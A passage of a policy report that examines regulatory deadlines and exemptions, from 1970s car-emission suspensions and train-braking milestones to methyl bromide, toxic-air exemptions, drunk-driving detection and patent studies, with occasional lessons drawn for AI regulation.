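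He found the companies' other objections less convincing. Chrysler said that up to 40% of its catalysts had failed in tests, but the EPA found that companies often counted any physical damage as a failure. One of Chrysler's examples had melted extensively but still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide. Cost was not a serious obstacle either. The Academy estimated that the control system on a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than the one on a 1973 car.

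### Catalysts on a tenth of sales

On 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus suspended the full limits for a year and set separate interim standards for California and the rest of the country.

| Standard | HC (grams per mile) | CO (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| Federal limit for 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 |
| National interim limit for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| California interim limit for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
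| Full limit under the 1970 Act | 0.41 | 3.4 |

He expected manufacturers to meet the national limits on most models by improving their engines, without catalysts. The California limits were strict enough to require a catalyst on every conventional passenger car sold there, and the state accounted for about a tenth of US sales. California had planned to allow 17 grams of CO in 1975, but the EPA set the limit at 9.0 to make sure that the companies used catalysts.

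The suspension therefore required each company to learn to make catalysts in modest numbers before it needed them for its whole range. Ruckelshaus had considered a single, moderately strict limit for the entire country, but manufacturers with the poorest technology might then have needed catalysts on nearly all their cars, while the leaders would have needed few or none and learned little about making them. The California limits instead required every manufacturer to fit catalysts to part of each model line it sold there.

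The plan also depended on the oil companies, because lead in petrol coats a catalyst and stops it working. The car makers could not have supplied almost lead-free petrol through their own research. In January 1973 the EPA had issued rules to make it available nationwide in time for the 1975 models.

Ruckelshaus expected the suspension to do only modest harm to air quality. His staff studied regions that were expected to need traffic restrictions to meet air-quality standards. They predicted no measurable difference in smog-forming oxidants in 21 of 26 regions, but no measurable difference in carbon monoxide in only 7 of 25. Both estimates assumed that cars sold from 1976 onwards would meet the full limits, so a longer delay would do more harm than Ruckelshaus had considered.

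### Chrysler and the good-faith condition

Chrysler was the hardest case under the Act's effort condition. Over the previous three years, it had spent between a tenth and a sixth as much on emission control as Ford or GM, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. That alone did not prove bad faith, since American Motors spent about the same as Chrysler in proportion to its market share.

Chrysler's choice of supplier was harder to defend. In the spring of 1972 its engineers favoured a catalyst from Engelhard Industries, and all nine cars in its durability tests of that type used Engelhard's version. In September it signed an agreement with Universal Oil Products instead, though it had not tried that company's version on any vehicle. Chrysler gave several technical reasons, but Ruckelshaus concluded that price, which differed by about $5 a car, had been a dominant influence.

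Engelhard suspected another motive. Its representative said that Chrysler had refused to buy from it partly because Engelhard had testified forcefully at the EPA's 1972 hearings. Two more days of hearings and six volumes of Chrysler's documents did not settle the matter, although Ruckelshaus found Engelhard's account of a disputed meeting more probable. Even the suspicion of retaliation is a problem for a regulator that depends on suppliers to contradict their customers. A firm that sells safety tools to AI developers would run a similar risk if it told a regulator that the tools were ready.

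Ruckelshaus found that Chrysler had met the good-faith condition, but "with serious reservations". He gave decisive weight to the risk that a finding of bad faith would force Chrysler to close in 1975, which would punish its workers and suppliers for decisions they had not made. He therefore required a very high degree of certainty before making that finding.

The condition was much weaker than it looked because its penalty was so severe that a large employer could expect the benefit of almost any doubt. A smaller penalty, such as a fee for each car sold under the suspension, would have been easier to impose on a company that had tried less hard than its rivals. The investigation still made Chrysler's decisions public, which may have embarrassed the company even though the finding was in its favor.

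### What happened to the deadline

Catalysts spread faster than Ruckelshaus had planned. GM fitted them to nearly all its 1975 cars, not only those it sent to California, and most other new American cars had them too. With a catalyst to clean the exhaust, engineers could tune the engine for better fuel economy, which mattered much more to buyers after the oil crisis began in late 1973.

In 1974 Congress postponed the full limits to the 1977 models and allowed one more suspension. The EPA granted that suspension in March 1975, partly because it feared that catalysts were producing sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress changed the dates again, to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide (CO), and let the EPA waive the CO limit for some 1981 and 1982 models. The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late, and the CO limit six years late, or eight for models with waivers.

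In 1973 the D.C. Circuit called the 1976 deadline an absolute judgment of Congress, and it relied on that firmness in taking a generous view of a one-year suspension. The Act bound the EPA, but Congress could still amend it, as the EU's legislators later amended their dates for high-risk AI.

Even so, the cars improved during the delay. The national interim limits cut permitted emissions to about half of the 1974 level, and to less than a fifth of what a car without controls emitted. The refusal to grant a suspension in May 1972 probably helped too. For the next nine months the companies had to prepare for the 1975 deadline, and Ruckelshaus noted that Chrysler's managers became more urgent about choosing a catalyst after he announced the refusal. If he had granted the suspension at once, the EPA might have had no basis for requiring catalysts even in California. No one can observe what would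 have happened in that case, but studies of patents approach the question in another way.

Vinsel also credits the EPA's assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975 with showing the regulator, the companies and their suppliers what the current technology could do. The difference between the two decisions supports this. In 1972 the EPA reasoned from three cars, one of them hypothetical, and a year later it could estimate a pass rate for each manufacturer. An exemption procedure can produce this kind of knowledge only if applicants must submit their test data and outsiders can question it. The EU delayed its high-risk AI rules without requiring companies to submit test data or open it to outside questioning.

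### The engine that was not ready in time

The deadline also influenced which technology became standard. A catalyst cleans the exhaust of an ordinary engine, so car makers could add it without rebuilding their factories. Honda's CVCC engine instead produced less pollution in the first place. Every Honda vehicle the EPA tested easily met the 1975 limits, and Honda reported that a converted GM Vega did too and used less fuel.

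The Academy considered Honda's system superior, particularly because its emission control was likely to last. But Ruckelshaus estimated that the other manufacturers would need well over five years to convert their production. He wrote that large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the full limits if these manufacturers had started work on alternative engines early in 1971. He called their slowness "disturbing and frustrating", though he accepted that the promise of such engines was easier to see in hindsight.

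Some people saw this as a reason for more delay, since an extra year might let companies move to something better than catalysts. Ruckelshaus disagreed. He thought the quickest way to spread a superior engine was to enforce strict limits as soon as they were feasible, because a company that already had the engine would then gain customers and its rivals would have to respond. His argument is persuasive for an engine that already exists, but less so for one that needs ten years of research, because a five-year deadline gives a company good reason to invest elsewhere.

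In January 1995, Honda again contradicted the industry's claims by announcing that a petrol engine could meet California's new ultra-low emission standard at a reasonable cost. Miller and Solomon recall that US car makers had criticised the standard as unrealistically expensive. After Honda's announcement, a Ford spokesperson said that probably all manufacturers had some vehicles that met the standard. As in 1964, the other manufacturers' existing capabilities became known only after a firm outside their group acted.

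### The contrast with airbags

The same car makers faced another technology-forcing rule in the 1970s, which was much less successful. The federal road-safety agency wanted cars to protect people in a crash without their having to do anything, which in practice meant airbags or automatic seat belts.

The legal status of the two rules supports Gerard and Lave's view that politics and implementation explain the difference. Congress had written the 90% cut and its date into the Clean Air Act, so the EPA could postpone them only on the Act's terms. The road-safety agency had written the airbag requirement itself, so a later administration could rewrite it. The agency postponed the requirement several times and cancelled it in 1981, although the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation two years later.

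The road-safety agency's crash test was also less settled than the EPA's exhaust test, whose method the EPA had set out in 1971. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that the road-safety agency could demand new technology, but delayed its rule because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The court reasoned that manufacturers could not fairly be asked to pass a test whose result might depend on which dummy they used.

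The interim standards for airbags and emissions had opposite effects on public support. While the full airbag rule was pending, manufacturers could instead install seat belts with a device that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most chose this cheaper option for their 1974 models. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring it. The interim emission limits led manufacturers to add catalysts, which most drivers never noticed, and the new cars often used less fuel than the previous year's.

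## Exemption records from rail, farming, power plants and road safety

Chrysler passed the good-faith test in the 1970 Clean Air Act largely because officials did not dare to fail the company. Lawmakers have tied extra time to other conditions. US railroads could get two more years to install automatic braking if they had finished specified parts of the work. Governments whose farmers wanted to keep using a banned pesticide had to research substitutes. A US president can exempt factories from limits on toxic air pollution by declaring that the technology isn't available. The US road-safety regulator can put off a rule on drunk-driving detectors if it explains the delay to Congress each year.

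### Automatic train braking

Positive train control (PTC) uses a computer on the locomotive to compare the train's speed and position with the limits ahead, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react. In September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Weeks later, Congress passed a law giving railroads until the end of 2015 to have PTC working on main lines that carry passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

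The technology already existed, since similar systems ran on a few lines. But the railroads had to install it on a huge scale and make each company's locomotives work with the equipment on other companies' tracks. A 2018 presentation published by APTA, the American public transport association, put the freight railroads' share of the work at 16,930 locomotives and 14,953 radio towers.

As the deadline approached, several large railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals rather than run illegally. Congress gave in and, according to testimony published by the U.S. Department of Transportation, passed an extension about two months before the deadline. Every railroad got three more years, regardless of its progress. Gersbach and Glazer's hold-up model predicts this outcome, but it assumes that firms hold back on purpose, whereas much of this delay was due to the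 size of the job.

The same law offered a further two years, to 31 December 2020, on stricter terms. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, had to approve any railroad that met six conditions, which the Federal Railroad Administration (2018) set out for the companies:

- It had installed all the PTC hardware in its plan by the end of 2018.
- It had acquired all the radio spectrum it needed.
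- It had trained enough employees.
- It had begun running PTC. A large freight railroad or Amtrak, the national passenger company, needed the system working, or on trial in normal service, on more than half of its territories or route miles. A smaller railroad needed a trial on only one territory, or could meet substitute criteria set by the FRA.
- Its plan included a schedule for finishing as soon as practicable, and no later than the end of 2020.
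- It certified in writing that it would comply fully by the date in that schedule.

An inspector can check most of these conditions by counting, so officials didn't have to decide whether a railroad had tried hard enough, as Ruckelshaus had to with Chrysler. The FRA could not refuse a railroad that qualified, so each company also knew that meeting the conditions would guarantee approval. This is close to the milestone approach that Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné's model supports.

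The conditions for small railroads were much easier to meet. A commuter railroad with ten lines could qualify by installing all its equipment and starting a trial on one line, while passengers on the other nine went without protection for up to two more years.

Many railroads were far behind in 2018. According to the APTA presentation, only 14 of the 40 had installed all their hardware, and 15 had started trials in normal service. PTC was running on 60% of the freight railroads' required route miles but only 25% of the passenger railroads'. About three months before the deadline, the chairman of a Senate committee warned that nine commuter railroads might not qualify for the extension (U.S. Senate, 2018).

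Almost all the railroads either finished or qualified for more time. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that four finished by the end of 2018 and that the FRA approved extensions for 36. That so many caught up late suggests the cut-off made railroads work faster, although some may already have had the equipment on order. The FRA could have helped earlier. In 2018 the GAO found that the FRA had not systematically explained the extension criteria to commuter railroads, even though the scheme depends on firms knowing what they have to achieve.

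The FRA published each railroad's progress every quarter, so outsiders could follow it, but the railroads reported the figures themselves. The national total could hide delays on commuter lines. At the end of 2019, PTC covered 96.3% of the required route miles but only about 55% of the commuter railroads' share, according to Mass Transit's *PTC progress continues in fourth quarter 2019 report* (2020). Freight lines dominated the total because they make up most of the mileage, even though a failure on a commuter line puts far more passengers at risk. The FRA considered eight railroads likely to miss the final deadline.

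The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) reported that by 30 September 2020 positive train control was working on 99.6% of the 57,537 required miles, leaving about 223 miles. On 29 December, two days before the final deadline, the agency announced that the system was working on every required mile.

The programme therefore met its final deadline, five years after the original one. During the delay, in December 2017, an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve in Washington State at almost 80 mph and derailed, killing three people. Crash investigators concluded that PTC would have prevented it.

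Milestones worked here because the railroads knew from the start what they had to buy, build and test. An AI regulator could set milestones for similar work. For example, the EU could have granted the second half of its high-risk delay only to providers that had documented their systems and assigned people to oversee them. Milestones are harder to write for research, since nobody can list in advance the steps to developing a watermark that survives rewriting.

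### Methyl bromide and the duty to do research

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. It also damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out such chemicals, required developed countries to stop using it by 2005, except for some quarantine treatments of traded goods and any "critical" uses that the treaty's members agreed to exempt.

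EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* quotes the treaty decision that defines when a use of methyl bromide is critical. Losing the chemical must cause a significant market disruption, and the user must have no technically and economically feasible alternative that suits the crop and the circumstances. The decision's text, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Decision IX/6*, also requires developed countries to show that they have research programmes in place to develop and deploy substitutes. Developing countries must show that they will adopt feasible alternatives as soon as they confirm that these suit local conditions, or that they have applied for help in finding them.

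In the United States, growers apply to the EPA each year. The government decides which uses to nominate, an international panel of technical and economic experts reviews the nominations, and the treaty's members vote on them. Each exemption lasts one year, but a country can apply again as often as it likes, so there is no final cutoff date.

The first exemptions went to 11 developed countries in March 2004, as Chemistry World reported. The United States was by far the largest user. Its exemptions fell from about 9,500 tonnes in 2005 to about 3,200 in 2010 and 235 in 2016, after which it stopped requesting them. Other countries kept requesting exemptions, and in 2018 UNEP's *Decision XXX/9* set terms for future requests. Exemptions therefore continued well over a decade after the ban was due in 2005, although for a small fraction of the original amount.

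Critics thought the early exemptions were far too generous, and the rules made such exemptions easy to grant. The government that nominates a use also determines whether it is critical, and its own farmers bear the cost if it decides the use is not. Economic feasibility is also easy to dispute, since almost any substitute costs more or yields less somewhere. The treaty's members recognised the problem in UNEP's *Decision Ex.II/1*, agreeing that feasible alternatives existed for most uses, though not always in the circumstances of the farmers asking for relief, and that exemptions were supposed to be "limited, temporary derogations".

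A second dispute concerned the stockpiles of methyl bromide that companies still held from before the ban. New production could add to the total while this old gas sat in storage. The members responded by setting separate limits on use and production. Under UNEP's *Decision XVII/9*, a country whose exemption exceeds its production limit must take the difference from stocks. If it may use 100 tonnes but produce or import only 80, the other 20 must come from storage. US rules followed this pattern, and EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009) divided that year's supply between new gas and stocks from before the phase-out.

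The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued in court that the EPA's first rule allowed too much new production when so much was already in storage. It lost in 2006, when the D.C. Circuit held that the members' decisions were international commitments that American courts could not enforce. Outsiders could therefore compare what the government allowed with the terms of an exemption, but they had no way to make the government keep to those terms.

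It is hard to say how much the research duty contributed to the decline, because the annual review also put pressure on every request, the panel could recommend less than a country wanted, and growers learned from farms that had already switched. The duty was weak. It applied to governments, so growers could get an exemption without doing any research. It also required a programme but no results, so a government could have satisfied it with token research.

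The members later asked for more in at least one case. UNEP's *Decision XXVI/6*, which covers exemptions for 2015 and 2016, recalls a request that Australia submit the available results of its research by a particular meeting. Requiring results is much better than requiring a research programme, because the expert panel can use the results to judge whether the work was serious, and growers elsewhere can use the findings.

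### Presidential exemptions from limits on toxic air pollution

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act limits emissions of mercury and other toxic substances. Paragraph (i)(4), quoted in the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Exempts Coal-Fired Power Plants from Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, lets the President exempt a plant for up to two years. The President must determine that the technology to meet the limit "is not available" and that an exemption is in the national security interests. The President can renew the exemption for two years at a time.

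Unlike the 1970 suspension clause for cars, paragraph (i)(4) doesn't require a hearing, an outside study or any effort by the plant's owner. The President has to report each exemption to Congress, but Congress doesn't have to approve it.

According to NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters*, no president had used this power in 55 years until President Trump used it seven times in 2025. In *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* (2025), EPA invited companies to email requests by 31 March but warned that a request did not entitle them to an exemption. On 8 April the President exempted a group of coal-fired power plants from new limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants. The Sierra Club, which is suing over the decision, counts 68 plants. Later proclamations covered chemical plants, factories that sterilise medical equipment, iron-ore processing and coke ovens, which turn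 coal into fuel for steelmaking.

The proclamations offered very little evidence. The one on coke ovens, which Earthjustice (2025) quotes in a court filing for the challengers, exempted eleven plants on the ground that the technology "does not exist in a commercially viable form" that would allow them to comply on time. Cost is a fair consideration, since equipment that would bankrupt every plant is hardly available. But findings on cost and timing should be supported by prices and estimates of how long installation takes. The EPA's 1973 suspension for cars rested on far more evidence.

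The challengers also say that the claim is wrong. The Sierra Club argues that the new coal limits require improvements from only a handful of especially poorly controlled plants. If so, most of the industry already has adequate equipment, and many of the exempt plants may not have needed relief. Opponents of the exemption for sterilisers say that many of the 40 factories it covers already use the technology in question. These are claims by litigants, but outsiders could easily test them by checking whether the control devices are installed. The law doesn't require anyone to check before the President decides.

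The timing is also odd. The coal limits were due to apply from 8 July 2027, but the President found the technology unavailable 27 months before any plant needed it and gave the plants until July 2029. Nobody could know in April 2025 what suppliers would be able to deliver by the time the limits applied. Deciding so early also removes any reason to find out. An owner who had already paid for better controls gained nothing from the 2025 exemptions, while a competitor who had waited could get two more years by emailing a request.

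Exempt coal plants must still meet the limits in force before the 2024 rule, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. These older limits serve as an interim standard that gives the public some protection, but unlike the 1975 interim limits for cars, they don't require plants to improve.

Twelve environmental groups sued on 12 June 2025. They argue that the power covers only individual plants that lack the technology, and they ask the court to cancel the exemptions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. In October, the legal news service Mealey's (2025) reported another suit concerning 50 chemical plants, and by December there was also a challenge to the coke-oven exemptions. Judges are often reluctant to question a president's view of national security. The finding on technology looks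 easier to challenge, because it is a factual claim about equipment that other plants may already use.

AI law could easily produce the same problem. Governments routinely describe advanced AI as a matter of national security, and the technology to make it safe is often unavailable. A clause that excused developers whenever a president or minister declared both conditions met would have no practical limit unless it also required published evidence and a separate decision for each model.

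### Drunk-driving detection in new cars

In 2021 Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency behind the airbag rule, to require every new car to have technology that detects a drunk or impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The system must be passive, meaning the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. It can measure alcohol directly, infer impairment from how the person drives, or do both.

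In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). The 2021 law cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year.

The full text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, sets these dates:

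| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| NHTSA issues the final rule | 15 November 2024 |
| Latest date for the rule if NHTSA extends the deadline | 15 November 2027 |
| Cars must comply | Two to three years after the rule |
| Special report to Congress if there is still no rule | After 15 November 2031 |

NHTSA can extend the deadline if it determines that a standard would not yet meet the normal legal tests for car safety, which require it to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". Until the standard is ready, the agency must report to Congress at least once a year on why it hasn't issued one, what technology is in use, what manufacturers can install and when it expects to finish.

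These terms bind only the regulator. Car makers have no duty until NHTSA writes the rule, and then they have at least two more years to comply, so they lose nothing while the technology remains unready. The 2027 date also looks less than firm, because if the rule is still missing four years later, the law requires only that NHTSA write a longer report with recommendations to Congress.

NHTSA has been late with the annual reports too. It sent the first in December 2024, four weeks after the due date, and the next in February 2026, fourteen months later. Neither report gave a date for the rule, although the law requires an expected timeline. In October 2026, The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet that opposes the mandate, noted that the agency had not yet proposed a rule.

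The reports are still useful because they let outsiders see when a forecast slips. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) reports that the agency reviewed 331 technologies and found no product on sale that could identify a driver impaired by alcohol. A joint research programme with the car industry expected to have a suitable breath sensor ready for licensing by the end of 2025, and carmakers would need another 18 to 24 months to put it in cars. In February 2026 the agency reported that the sensors were still not ready for cars sold to the public and that its findings had not changed materially.

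The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) disagrees, stating that the technology "already exists today". The disagreement is partly because working devices exist, but NHTSA accepts none of them as both passive and accurate enough. Some US states are testing breath sensors in their own vehicles, but drivers have to breathe towards them, which the law doesn't accept. NHTSA knew of one announced camera system for production cars that would look for signs of alcohol.

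NHTSA's best argument is about accuracy. It estimates that Americans make 227 billion driving trips a year and warns that even a system that is right 99.9% of the time could make millions or tens of millions of mistakes. If the error rate applied equally to every trip, there would be about 227 million mistakes a year. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving trips in 2020. On those figures, a system in every car would correctly stop almost all the drunk-driving trips but also about 227 million sober ones, so nearly two out of three stops would be wrong. Ofcom faces the same problem with tools that scan for abuse images.

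That calculation is too pessimistic for a sensor that measures alcohol. A driver who has drunk nothing is much easier to classify than one just under the legal limit, and NHTSA describes the unacceptable error rate as a problem around that limit. According to the findings in the law, 68% of fatal drunk-driving crashes in 2019 involved a driver at 0.15 or higher, almost twice the limit of 0.08. A first standard that acted only on very high readings might prevent many of the deaths with far fewer mistakes. It would have made a sensible interim standard, though Congress would probably have to permit it because the law's alcohol test uses the legal limit.

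NHTSA also needs a way to test the devices. It has built a prototype machine that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it reports that it cannot study how the inside of a car affects the readings, because no production car has a suitable sensor. Manufacturers have little reason to install one before they know what test it must pass. NHTSA could pay for a trial fleet fitted with sensors, or Congress could require manufacturers to supply one in return for the extra time.

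The delay has also given opponents more chances to end the programme. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 against removing the programme's funding, and that a bill to repeal the law was waiting for a committee vote. Opponents call the device a "kill switch" and fear that the government will control cars, but the law doesn't give it that power. The car makers' trade association objects that a false alarm on one trip in 10,000 would stop thousands of sober drivers every day. By NHTSA's count of trips, the figure would be about 62,000 a day once every car had the system.

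A finished rule with a fixed date might still have been delayed. In 2024 NHTSA gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit new cars with better automatic emergency braking, which stops a car before it hits another vehicle or a pedestrian. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that in November 2026, almost three years before the deadline, the agency proposed giving the whole industry a grace period until 2031 because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that the government was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking.

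### Which conditions outsiders could check

| Programme | Condition for more time | What outsiders could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train braking | Set stages of installation and testing | Quarterly counts for each railroad, reviewed by the GAO | Missed 2015; finished by the extended date of 2020 |
| Methyl bromide | No feasible alternative, and research in place | Nominations, expert reviews and reported stocks, but little on the quality of early research | Exemptions continued for over a decade after the 2005 ban, in shrinking amounts |
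| Toxic air pollution | A president's finding on technology and national security | Equipment at each plant, but only after the decision | Coal exemptions run to July 2029 and can be renewed |
| Drunk-driving detection | NHTSA's finding that no standard is yet practicable, with annual reports | Published reasons and forecasts | Missed 2024; no proposal by October 2026; extension ends in November 2027 |

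Only the railroads finished by a date that Congress had fixed in advance. They had the condition easiest to check, but also the easiest technical problem. A rule that required them to invent positive train control (PTC) might have failed even with the same milestones, so the comparison can't show how much the condition itself achieved.

The drunk-driving mandate suggests that regulators should not rely on disclosure alone. NHTSA publishes more about the progress of drunk-driving sensors than the governments that nominated methyl bromide uses had to publish about their research, yet no company loses anything when that progress is poor. By contrast, a railroad that was behind schedule knew exactly which locomotives it had to equip, and by when, to stay within the law. Annual reports on the sensors would put more pressure on car makers if each report also triggered a duty, such as supplying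 test vehicles or paying into a research fund until a sensor passed.

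## Statistical studies of whether such deadlines produced new technology

Patent studies suggest that strict pollution rules led firms to invent more than they otherwise would have, at least for cars and power plants. There is much less evidence on exemptions. Nobody appears to have isolated how postponing a deadline affects invention, or measured whether AI rules have changed research on safety tools.

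### What a fair comparison needs

A deadline has produced new technology only if, without it, firms would have invented that technology later or not at all. To test this, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the deadline. Suppose patents on exhaust controls rise from 50 a year to 120 after a new limit takes effect, while patents on other car parts rise by 20%. If exhaust patents would otherwise have grown at the same rate, they would have reached 60 a year, so the limit accounts for the additional 60.

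The effect of relief is harder to assess. If the regulator then postpones the limit and the count falls to 90, the postponement may have removed the pressure to invent, or engineers may have already solved the main problem. A researcher needs a similar rule that was not postponed for comparison. Regulators also tend to postpone deadlines when the technology is behind, so postponed rules would show less progress than others even if the relief did no harm.

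### Patents on cleaner and safer cars

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, come close to comparing a firm deadline with a soft one by studying the US emission standards and the airbag rule. They counted 2,108 successful US patent applications by firms on emission control and 6,357 on car safety between 1968 and 1998. They read the abstracts to remove irrelevant patents, such as those for catalysts used in power plants.

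Their statistical model relates the number of patents each year to the estimated cost of the required equipment a year earlier, a measure of how strict the rules were. It also includes the total number of car patents, to account for general changes in inventiveness, and a separate effect for each year, to capture whatever the other two variables miss.

For emission control, the cost of the equipment had no significant effect on patents. The year effects were positive and significant in the 1970s and 1990s, when strict new limits were on the way, but not in the 1980s, when the government added none. Lee and colleagues conclude that the rules stimulated invention, and that the cost measure did not show this because it averages over a decade without new limits. That is plausible, but a year effect also includes everything else that happened that year. In the 1970s, for instance, expensive petrol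 gave car makers another reason to improve their engines.

The year effects kept rising until 1976 or 1977 despite the three short postponements of 1973 to 1975, perhaps because firms always had a deadline close ahead. The effects then fell for the rest of the decade. Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to firms doing most of their inventing one to three years before a standard applies. But the final deadlines were 1980 and 1981, three to five years after the peak. The peak fits better with the 1978 deadline, which firms faced until Congress moved it in 1977.

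The longer postponement may have weakened the incentive to invent in a way the short ones did not. But the same pattern could have arisen if engineers had by then worked out the next generation of catalysts, which reached the market in 1980. A single series of patents isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

For safety, the cost measure did have a significant effect, but a closer analysis found it only for airbags, not for seat belts. Lee and colleagues see this as evidence that regulation helped produce the airbag, whereas earlier research credited customers' growing interest in safety. Their measure can't settle that dispute because it partly reflects demand. The estimated cost of safety equipment rises when manufacturers fit airbags, whether a rule requires them or buyers want them.

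The two patent series also have similar shapes, with growth in the 1970s and 1990s and a dip in the 1980s. Yet most new cars had catalysts by 1975, while General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then stopped offering them for years. Someone who saw only the patents could not tell which rule had protected people, which is a serious weakness in using patents to measure whether a safety deadline worked.

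Lee and colleagues also checked whether American firms responded more than foreign firms selling in the same market. After allowing for foreign patents, they found extra American invention in emission control from 1970 to 1974, but in only one year of the 1990s. The effect seems to have been strongest when the technology was new.

In *Forcing technological change*, Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) combined patents with expert interviews, engineers' conference papers and learning curves, which show how performance or cost improves with experience. They concluded that the strict standards played an important part in forcing innovation and shaped its later direction. Component suppliers were important inventors in the 1970s, but car makers gradually took over that role. If AI follows the same course, a regulator that asks only the large developers what is feasible could miss the first good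 tools, because outside suppliers may be the ones developing them.

### Sulphur scrubbers before and after 1990

A rule can also affect what kind of technology firms invent. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, studied scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal-fired power plants. From 1977 US law required most new coal plants to install a scrubber that removed 90% of the gas, and a plant gained nothing by removing more. In 1990 Congress replaced this requirement with tradable permits. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted, so a plant that removed more could sell its spare permits.

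Popp combined a count of sulphur-control patents going back to 1900 with data on 180 scrubbers. Each patent added to a stock of knowledge, which took time to spread and gradually went out of date. Popp then tested whether scrubbers were better or cheaper when this stock was larger, accounting for the rules each plant faced and the price of low-sulphur coal.

| | Patents from before the 1990 law took effect | Patents from the 1990s |
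|---|---|---|
| Gain in share of sulphur dioxide removed, per patent after four years | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| Gain from one year's patents | 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points | 1.58 percentage points |
| Annual saving in a scrubber's running costs, per patent after four years | $4,077 | $6,445 |

Under the 90% rule, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but hardly any better at removing pollution. A scrubber cost about $3 million a year to run on average, and inventors produced roughly 70 relevant patents a year, so one year's patents would have cut that cost by more than 9%. Of the scrubbers that plants installed under the 1977 rule, 44% removed exactly 90% of the pollution and 17% removed more. Of the 26 in the sample that came under the 1990 law, 73% removed at least 95%.

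Popp considered whether the older patents had contained better methods that nobody needed until 1990. To check, he repeated the calculation assuming that a patent has its greatest effect 17 years after it is granted. The older patents still made almost no difference to removal.

The permits did not increase the amount of invention. Patents fell slightly after 1990, partly because plants could now switch to low-sulphur coal, which had become much cheaper to transport. Plants that still chose a scrubber were probably those with the most to gain from a good one, which may explain some of the improvement. The comparison of the two systems of regulation also rests on only 26 scrubbers.

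Even so, the finding is a useful warning for anyone drafting a requirement. If an AI law set a fixed pass mark for watermark detection, providers would have good reason to look for a cheaper way to reach it and little reason to make watermarks harder to remove. Popp also mentions the ratchet effect described in Puller's model as another possible discouragement under the old rule, but did not test it.

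### Did the rule come before the inventions?

If firms respond to a law before it passes, a comparison of the years before and after will understate its effect. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found that both regulation and the expectation of regulation stimulated invention in sulphur control, and that regulation stimulated it more than public spending on research did. They also found that the strictness of regulation influenced which technical path firms took, and that wide use of the equipment gave operators experience that contributed to later improvements.

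For nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants, innovation in control technologies seems to have followed strict rules. A review that Hounshell co-wrote found, using patents from Japan, Germany and the United States, that innovation began only after each government had such rules in place. The three countries adopted them at different times, so a worldwide trend in engineering would be unlikely to explain the pattern. This makes it better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

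Inventors also build on work from other countries. In a separate study, Popp found that inventors responded to their own country's environmental rules and not to foreign ones. But American inventors of nitrogen-oxide controls drew heavily on earlier foreign patents. A country that delays its deadline may therefore find the technology easier to develop when it acts, because others have done some of the work. Researchers who studied only that country could wrongly conclude that the delay had been harmless.

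### California's zero-emission vehicle mandate

California's mandate for zero-emission vehicles should be a good test of relief from deadlines, because the state relaxed it so often. Manufacturers had not yet produced such vehicles when California adopted the mandate in 1990, according to *Pushing New Technology into the Market* (McConnell and Leard, 2021). *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021) explains that the rule in practice favored battery-electric cars.

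The original rule required 2% of the largest manufacturers' sales in the state to be zero-emission from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In 1996 the state dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. In 1998 and 2001 it let manufacturers meet part of the remaining quota with very clean petrol cars and hybrids, and in 2003 it postponed the start to 2005.

Sierzchula and Nemet (2015), in *Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies*, examine how to judge such a mandate before the product is on sale. Prototypes are useful evidence alongside patents because they show that a firm has made the parts work together. But a firm may also build a prototype to show a regulator that it is trying, without intending to sell it, so regulators would have to ask what the prototype can do and how much it would cost to produce.

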